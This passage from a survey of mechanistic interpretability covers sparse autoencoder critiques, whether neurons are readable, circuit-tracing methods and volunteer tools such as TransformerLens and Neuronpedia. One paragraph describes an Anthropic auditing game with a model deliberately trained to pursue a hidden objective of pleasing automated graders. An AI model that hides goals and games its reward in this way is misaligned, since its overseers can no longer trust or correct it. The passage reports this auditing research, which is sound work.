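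Many papers reported figures that sounded much better by using a measure called loss recovered. Loss is a model's average prediction error. Replacing an activation with zeros raises the loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, zeros raise it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.3. The autoencoder has then recovered 97 percent of the loss. But the model is now as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 10 equally likely tokens (e^2.3), up from about 7 (e^2). Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's study, agreed in the thread that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda also accepted the problem, but he guessed that SAEs could still be useful and thought researchers should judge them on practical tasks.

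### Random networks and random features

A different worry is that SAE features might look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this at the University of Bristol in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the later version of the study of random transformers mentioned in the section on the origin of SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomized models, and had a language model describe the features and use the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active.

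The features of the scrambled models scored much like those of the trained ones, especially for larger models. Only a control in which each word received a new random code every time it appeared scored close to chance. The scrambled models probably scored well because language is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a scrambled network passes on much of that structure. But their features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those of trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A good score therefore shows that a feature can be described, but the model may not have learned it.

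In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare results like this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probing and even causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, so the problem isn't limited to SAEs.

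Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. OpenAI's TopK design recovered 43 percent.

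They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, keeping the feature directions close to their random starting points, and compared them with ordinary SAEs.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions held near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

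The baseline was less random than the table suggests. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a direction at that limit still has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the directions were completely frozen, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Frozen directions still detected concepts as well as trained ones, probably because some of the 73,728 random features will match any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues, who were mostly at Russian universities and institutes, present their work as a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general.

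### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Nearly all the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues, at Cornell and Berkeley, argue that SAEs are the wrong method for such tasks. To detect harmful intent, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe on the full activation, which contains everything in the SAE's reconstruction and more. To make a model write about a subject, they can ask it to. But neither a probe nor a prompt produces a list of concepts that the researcher had not thought of.

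Their examples include a project that used SAE features to look for what makes people click on news headlines, and another that looked for the concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. In both, the researchers were looking for concepts they had not specified in advance. Rajiv Movva, one of the two lead authors of the argument, also led the headline project, so he is not a neutral judge of it. OpenAI's discovery of the "toxic persona" feature is also a fairly good example of finding an unspecified concept, although its researchers already knew which misbehaviour they wanted to explain.

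The best-known test of this kind on a safety problem is an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using techniques that included SAEs and searching the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

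This showed that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but not that the teams needed them. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning and needs no access to a model's internals, was a good alternative in the same game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand than his group had realised. He and others had also used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without any labelled examples of gender. A simpler method, deleting gendered words, later did well on the same task. Marks still thinks the SAE approach could matter for problems where no one can collect the examples needed to isolate an unwanted behaviour.

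Anthropic has continued to work with SAEs, most recently in the fellows' project on turn-averaged features from June 2026. By then, researchers mostly expected less of them. In the discussion of DeepMind's report, one participant compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way to sort data into groups that may or may not match anything real. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way.

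### Are the neurons readable after all?

All of this work assumed that individual neurons were too tangled to study, so SAEs, good or bad, were addressing a real problem. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, disputed that in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. While at OpenAI, he had helped Chris Olah find the examples that persuaded many researchers of superposition, and he now thinks those examples were misread.

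Those examples came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a pairing that seemed arbitrary. Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to a news summary by Newsroom America (2026). In another example, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

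He also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, rather than combining unrelated things. Larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

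He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that develop new uses from old ones during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how one decides whether a neuron has one job or two.

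A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave firmer numbers. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Curt Tigges, the lead author, had earlier co-written both SAEBench and the paper by Leask and colleagues. When the team set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Much of a neuron's effect therefore occurs when it is strongly active, which is also when it is easiest to describe.

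AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. With these descriptions, a second model was 95 percent accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and substituted the activations that a model predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the team considered repairable. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

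#### Replies

Independent researchers and fellows responded within weeks. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the sparsity test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons per token each model needs to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent. In the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number.

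| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person cannot read an explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for each token, however clear each neuron is. The same study found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 8 percent, once a shared expert that runs on every token is included. The study has not yet tested the claim that 90 percent of neurons have one main job.

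*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), by another LessWrong user, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Average loss on ordinary text gives little evidence about that, because a weak activation that hardly matters on most text might matter a lot in a rare, dangerous case.

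The strongest support came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

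They also tested neurons on safety tasks, which makes their results easier to compare with the SAE literature. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAE features also do worse than supervised classifiers at detecting a known concept, but neurons, unlike SAEs, need no extra training.

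More senior researchers were less enthusiastic. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

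Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could remain elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier forum post, points out that neurons can have several meanings without superposition, so the two are separate questions. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and across all layers there are far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. So even if each neuron stands for one thing, the stream must hold many things in superposition, which is the problem Cunningham and colleagues built their autoencoders to solve.

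### What is left of the 2023 claim

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a simple method that needs no labels could resolve superposition in language models. Resolving superposition would mean recovering the concepts a model uses, which SAEs don't do reliably. Their features change with the size of the dictionary and leave out information the model needs. The automated scores that made the 2023 result persuasive are weak evidence, because SAEs trained on random networks can get similar scores. The paper's patching test is better evidence, but it mainly compared SAEs with principal components. A comparison with partly random autoencoders would now be more convincing.

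A narrower claim has held up. SAEs can produce a long list of candidate concepts, many of them meaningful, and researchers sometimes find something in the list that they would not have thought to look for. They still have to confirm the finding by other means, and should first check whether searching the training data or looking at the neurons would have been enough. Much of the evidence for this claim came from the people who had worked hardest on the method, including Nanda and the fellows he mentored.

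## Tracing computations through a model

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of concepts, but it doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. To find that out, researchers look for the circuit behind a behaviour. They first did this by hand, through long series of patching experiments.

### Removing connections one by one

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that the manual studies followed the same three steps. Researchers first chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a way to measure it. They then divided the network into a graph whose nodes are feed-forward layers and attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer), and whose edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another. Finally, they patched the parts one at a time and discarded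 those that made little difference to the measurement.

The team automated the last step with an algorithm named ACDC. One of their test cases was a behaviour that Michael Hanna and two co-authors had already analysed by hand. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. A corrupted prompt uses a start year ending in 01, so almost any ending fits.

ACDC starts at the output and works backward. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along that edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

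D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

where G is the full model, H is the part that remains so far, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher value removes more edges.

On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges. The manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in its circuit. ACDC also beat two older methods on three of five known circuits, but Conmy and colleagues reported that it fails at some settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did poorly when the team patched in activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when they patched in zeros.

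The paper lists Arthur Conmy as independent and his co-authors under University College London, Cambridge and the non-profit FAR AI. Some of them did part of the work at Redwood Research, another non-profit.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, which is impractical for large models. In Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher might want to patch.

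Neel Nanda's attribution patching, which he described in a 2023 post, estimates all the effects at once. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, then makes one backward pass through the clean run. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is how much the measured behaviour changes when each activation changes slightly. The estimate is

L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

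where L is the measure of behaviour and e_clean and e_corr are the activation's values on the two prompts.

The formula assumes that L changes linearly with the activation. If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient at 2 is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. But if L levels off as the activation rises from 2 to 5, the true effect might be only 0.6.

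In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested whether such a rough estimate is good enough to find circuits. They scored every edge, kept the highest-scoring ones, and compared the results with circuits found by hand for the year task, completing a sentence with the right name, and writing Python documentation. Attribution patching did better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

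Yet the estimates were poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. Ranking edges evidently requires less accuracy than measuring them, although the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard for judging the rankings. On the same task, running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than attribution patching alone. Attribution patching can't use ACDC's usual measure, KL divergence, because that measure is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero.

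The project grew out of a hackathon at ARENA, a training programme. Aaquib Syed was at the University of Maryland, and the paper lists Can Rager and Conmy as independent.

Google DeepMind took up the method in 2024. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and two colleagues at the company, including Nanda, compared several fast approximations on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found attribution patching clearly the best (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). They credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with suggesting the same approximation.

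The AtP* paper identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is that an attention head may already be giving nearly all of its attention to one token. A slight change then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, although a full patch could redirect the head. The paper's improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the remaining steps.

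The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises L by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large, the estimated total is 0.05, and the component looks unimportant. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Kramár and colleagues then check the top candidates with real patches. They also patch random groups of the other components to put an upper limit on any effect they may have missed.

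Others have continued to improve the approximation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a version by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that accounts for the curvature of L. One of the paper's authors worked independently and without funding.

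### Transcoders

These methods can show that a feed-forward layer matters, but not what it computes. Sparse autoencoders help only partly, because a researcher can find one feature before the layer and another after it, but the path between them runs through many neurons whose responses change with the input. A patch might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would activate the later feature too.

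Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by training a substitute for the layer. Their transcoder takes the layer's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z is a long list of feature strengths. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

A transcoder is trained with a sparse autoencoder's loss, except that the target is the layer's output instead of its input, so the features have to reproduce what the layer does.

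Each feature has an encoder direction e, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream. Since the stream is a running sum, feature i in an earlier layer contributes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of feature j in a later layer at the same token. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. If dᵢ is (1, 0) and eⱼ is (0.5, 0.2), the connection has a weight of 0.5 on every prompt. Feature i then adds 1.5 to feature j's input when its strength is 3, and 0.5 when its strength is 1. The researcher can trace feature j back to its strongest contributors, then repeat the process for each of them.

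The team trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and on two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active features, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as sparse autoencoders. The team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have favoured them. In a blind test of 50 random features of each kind, the team could interpret 41 transcoder and 38 autoencoder features.

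They also tried to work out what a feature detects without looking at any text that activates it. They traced one feature's connections and found contributions from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. On the year task, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same.

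Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia. Both had grants from AI Safety Support, and Dunefsky also had one from the Long-Term Future Fund. Anthropic's interpretability team had suggested the idea but had not explored it. A conversation with Joshua Batson of Anthropic inspired the project.

Other groups were building circuits from features at about the same time. Ge and colleagues at Fudan University also used transcoders. Sam Marks and others, in a project led from Northeastern University, connected sparse autoencoder features using gradient estimates like Nanda's. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues had already traced a small feature circuit for closing parentheses, but they had to delete features one at a time.

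### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic scaled up the approach. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer l is

ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l),

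where a(k) holds the feature strengths at layer k and W(k→l) contains the directions those features write to layer l. An ordinary transcoder may need a chain of near-identical features to carry one concept through several layers. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature, which shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. When the transcoder replaced all the feed-forward layers of the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. To study one prompt, they therefore added error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the original layers' output. They also held the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, so that each feature's input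 was a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

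*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Attribution graphs can also reveal methods that are hard to guess from the output. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen's team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9.

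Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is "essentially the same as that of Dunefsky et al." They also credit Ge's team with similar work and Conmy's with automating circuit discovery. Their additions include cross-layer features, error terms, a different pruning method and an interactive viewer. Neither side developed this line of work alone, since the transcoder project began with a suggestion from Anthropic and Batson was the senior author of *Circuit Tracing*.

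### The circuit-tracer library and outside replications

Anthropic released the viewer but not a complete program for making the graphs. Two participants in its Fellows Program, Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote one with Lindsey and Ameisen. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds a graph from a single prompt, displays it and lets the user change features to test the explanation. The library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools, partly because it keeps most of the transcoder on disk until needed. Users can also make graphs on Neuronpedia without their own computing resources.

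The library doesn't train transcoders, which is the step that takes the most computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, would take about 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

In a post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two start-ups, they report that outside replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B also used both the two-step route and the shortcut on the Dallas question. EleutherAI wrote its own software for making the graphs. Cross-layer transcoders generally performed better than ordinary ones, even with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically.

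*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the start-up Goodfire, tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the year task. The researchers found features that favour larger numbers, as expected. The neurons in Hanna's manual study adjusted to the start year, but some of the strongest features favoured large years almost regardless of it. One could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the prediction only when the start year's last two digits were between 06 and 14. This may be partly because the team chose the features using a single prompt about 1711.

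### Where circuit tracing breaks down

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The most basic gap in their graphs is that they show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but did not show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

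Error terms are another problem because they have no explanation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes over the scrambled text were errors, so the team could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features. If a model makes up an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" feature, the graph will not show this unless the researcher suspects it and adds the feature.

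A graph also explains only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint post that transcoders can also break up structures in the model's activations. For example, other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

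The hardest problem is that a transcoder can compute the right output in a different way from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy network whose true circuit is known. Suppose layer 1 computes A from the input and layer 2 computes B from A. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can write B directly into layer 2's output, so the graph shows one step where the model uses two. The sparsity penalty can encourage this because it rewards using fewer features. Preliminary evidence points to the same problem in real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

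The main way to check these graphs is to intervene on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

### Use in 2026

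Researchers still use and study these methods. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues includes ACDC among the field's techniques, and researchers continued that year to work on correcting attribution patching and on the faithfulness of transcoders. There is less public evidence that the frontier labs rely on circuit tracing. Lindsey and Gurnee, two core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*, have since worked on the Jacobian lens, and Anthropic's published account of its Claude Opus 4.6 audit features natural language autoencoders. This suggests that Anthropic's emphasis has shifted, though not that the company has given up attribution graphs.

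## Software and teaching material built by volunteers

Probing, patching and steering all require copying an activation partway through a model's run and sometimes changing it before the run continues. Large companies write their own software for this. Most people outside these companies use a few free tools, several of which began as one-person projects, either unpaid or funded by a short grant.

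### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research. He explains in its README that there were good free tools for using and training language models but very little for examining their internals. He modelled the core of the library on Garcon, Anthropic's private tool for that purpose, which Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built.

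TransformerLens gives every internal activation a name and lets the user save or change it. This short program patches one activation in GPT-2 Small, using the "Bob" and "Vanessa" example from the first section:

```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

original = "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to"
altered = "Then, Alice and Vanessa went to the store. Alice gave a snack to"

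_, saved = model.run_with_cache(altered)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = saved["blocks.11.hook_in"][:, -1]
    return activation

scores = model.run_with_hooks(
    original, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.11.hook_in", patch)])
```

The first line downloads the model and adds "hooks", named points where the user's code can read or change activations. `run_with_cache` runs the model on the altered text and saves a copy of every activation. `blocks.11.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the last of the model's 12 layers, which the library numbers from 0. The index −1 selects the last token, "to", where the activation is a list of 768 numbers.

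`run_with_hooks` then runs the original text up to that point and passes the activation to `patch`, which overwrites the 768 numbers with the saved ones. The last layer then finishes the run. If "Vanessa" now scores higher than "Bob", the earlier layers had already moved the name to the last token. To find where that happened, the researcher changes the 11 to a lower number and runs the program again.

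ACDC, the tuned lens and Nanda's own Othello work used TransformerLens, and Hanna and colleagues made it the default engine of circuit-tracer. A supporter commenting on *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a Manifund page that asked for donations to the project, wrote that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library by 2025, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

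### The cost of rewriting every model

Until version 3, TransformerLens loaded a model's parameters into its own version of the transformer instead of running the model's original code. This let a researcher write an experiment once and run it on any supported model, but someone had to write and check new code for each new kind of model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this the library's biggest pain point. Support lagged behind the models that people wanted to study, and any departure from the original code could introduce a bug.

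By default, TransformerLens also adjusted a model's parameters in ways that make its activations easier to analyse without changing its predictions. For example, it removed the average from everything a layer adds to the residual stream, so an addition of (5, 3, 1) became (2, 0, −2). This doesn't affect GPT-2's predictions, because the model's rescaling step subtracts the average anyway. But the component along the direction (1, 0, 0) changes from 5 to 2. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's activations may therefore give wrong results on the adjusted ones.

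Version 3 of TransformerLens, released on 17 April 2026, keeps each model's original Hugging Face code. A short adapter for each architecture matches the model's parts to TransformerLens's names for them. At release, version 3 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2 came out.

According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the new version also leaves a model's parameters unchanged unless the user asks for the old adjustments. This removes one source of error, but a researcher who moves an old experiment to the new version and forgets to ask for the adjustments may get different activations from the same prompt. At its release, version 3 also lacked the old setting for spreading a model across several graphics processors, which matters most for large models.

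### SAELens

Joseph Bloom, who worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at MATS, started SAELens. It became the main library for SAE code when Bryce Meyer, who then maintained TransformerLens, removed that library's own SAE functions. Meyer directed users to SAELens in his announcement of *TransformerLens 2.0*.

SAELens saves researchers from writing their own code to train an SAE or load someone else's. To load one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, for example, a user gives the names of the collection and the layer. SAELens downloads the SAE and provides its encoder and decoder as functions. Both accept activations from any source, so the user doesn't need TransformerLens to run the model.

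David Chanin, who led the feature absorption study, is now the main developer. He has added newer designs such as Matryoshka SAEs. He has also added SynthSAEBench, a ready-made set of artificial activations with known features that developers can use to test new designs.

### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets people explore a model's features in a web browser, without writing code or renting a graphics processor. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and soon turned it into a game. Players explained what a neuron responds to, and a language model scored their explanations. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

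The Neuronpedia game served only one narrow research question, so in early 2024 Lin closed it and rebuilt the site for researchers, under Bloom's direction. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small provided about 295,000 features. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely, with a box for trying new text. The site now covers 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and visitors can search more than 50 million features, steer models and generate attribution graphs.

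Frontier labs have often released interpretability work through Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind released the original Gemma Scope there, and posts on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announce many of the later releases.

| Date of post | Developer | What visitors can use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic and its fellows | Attribution graphs for their own prompts |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, with more than 64 million features across ten models |
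| April 2026 | OpenAI | A viewer for a small model of Python code with very few connections |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The Jacobian lens |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's fellows | The J++ lens |

The labs benefit because people can test their methods without installing anything. The demos run on models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so a company can show how a method works without exposing the internals of its commercial models. Neuronpedia's staff and volunteers also build on the labs' releases. In the first week after Anthropic released the Jacobian lens, Neuronpedia added it for ten more models. It also offered ready-made lenses for 36 models and asked volunteers to contribute more.

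Appearing on the site does not guarantee a release's quality. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna advise researchers to be cautious about using the OpenAI release because it was not yet fully validated.

### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people to use interpretability tools. Its founder, Callum McDougall, who now works at Google DeepMind, wrote online tutorials in which students build GPT-2 from scratch and use the TransformerLens library to reproduce well-known results. He has called the library invaluable in creating ARENA.

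ARENA also runs a four- or five-week in-person course in London. One week is on interpretability and covers linear probes, superposition and SAEs. By the summer of 2026 that week also covered activation oracles and attribution graphs, the first of which Anthropic had published little more than a year earlier.

According to ARENA (2026), about 370 people applied for its January and February 2026 course, and it received 571 applications for the next one, in May and June. The 26 people who finished the May and June course rated their ability to identify circuits at 4.3 out of 10 before it and 7.9 after it. They estimated that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks instead of one.

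These are participants' own ratings, and the group was highly selected, with 12 of the 26 holding or pursuing a doctorate. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the course, but all six had their offers before it began. ARENA (2025) told applicants that earlier alumni had gone on to MATS, LASR Labs, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of them would surely have got there without the course.

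Interpretability was the most popular week, but one participant asked whether the course should spend less time on it because the industry's priorities had shifted.

The online tutorials probably reach more people than the course. Zach Goldfine, who was learning from them in 2026, built a program that helps AI coding agents replicate interpretability papers. He first used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, with six open-weight models.

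### Downloads, and the university alternatives

The best-known alternatives come from universities. A team at Northeastern University developed nnsight, which lets users write ordinary Python code as if they already had a model's activations. According to PyPI's *nnsight* page, the library carries out each instruction when the model's run reaches the relevant point. It works with any model built in PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, so it never needed each model to be rewritten, as TransformerLens did. Users can also run the same code on the team's servers to study models too large for their own computers.

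The names of internal parts differ between models, and an nnsight user has to know them. TransformerLens uses one set of names for all the models it supports, and Clément Dumas's nnterp adds a similar feature to nnsight. The designs of TransformerLens and nnsight are now closer, since version 3 of TransformerLens also runs the original model, as nnsight does.

Stanford's pyvene is another library for interventions. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed it with 800 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub. Neuronpedia had 794 in April 2026. Stars show interest in a project but not how many people use it.

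Download counts reflect use more closely. DepScope's *transformer_lens* (2026) lists 19,775 downloads a week for TransformerLens on 17 April. The same site lists 18,241 a week for SAELens, without a date, and 6,807 for nnsight on 20 March. SAELens had 2,577 downloads in a month about two months after its first release, so its download rate has since grown roughly thirtyfold.

The download figures for TransformerLens and SAELens overlap because installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, so many people who downloaded TransformerLens may have wanted only SAELens. The Python Packaging User Guide also calls download counts highly inaccurate, partly because the standard installer keeps copies of packages and doesn't always download them again. The figures suggest that both volunteer libraries are widely used, probably more than nnsight, but they are too rough for a precise ranking.

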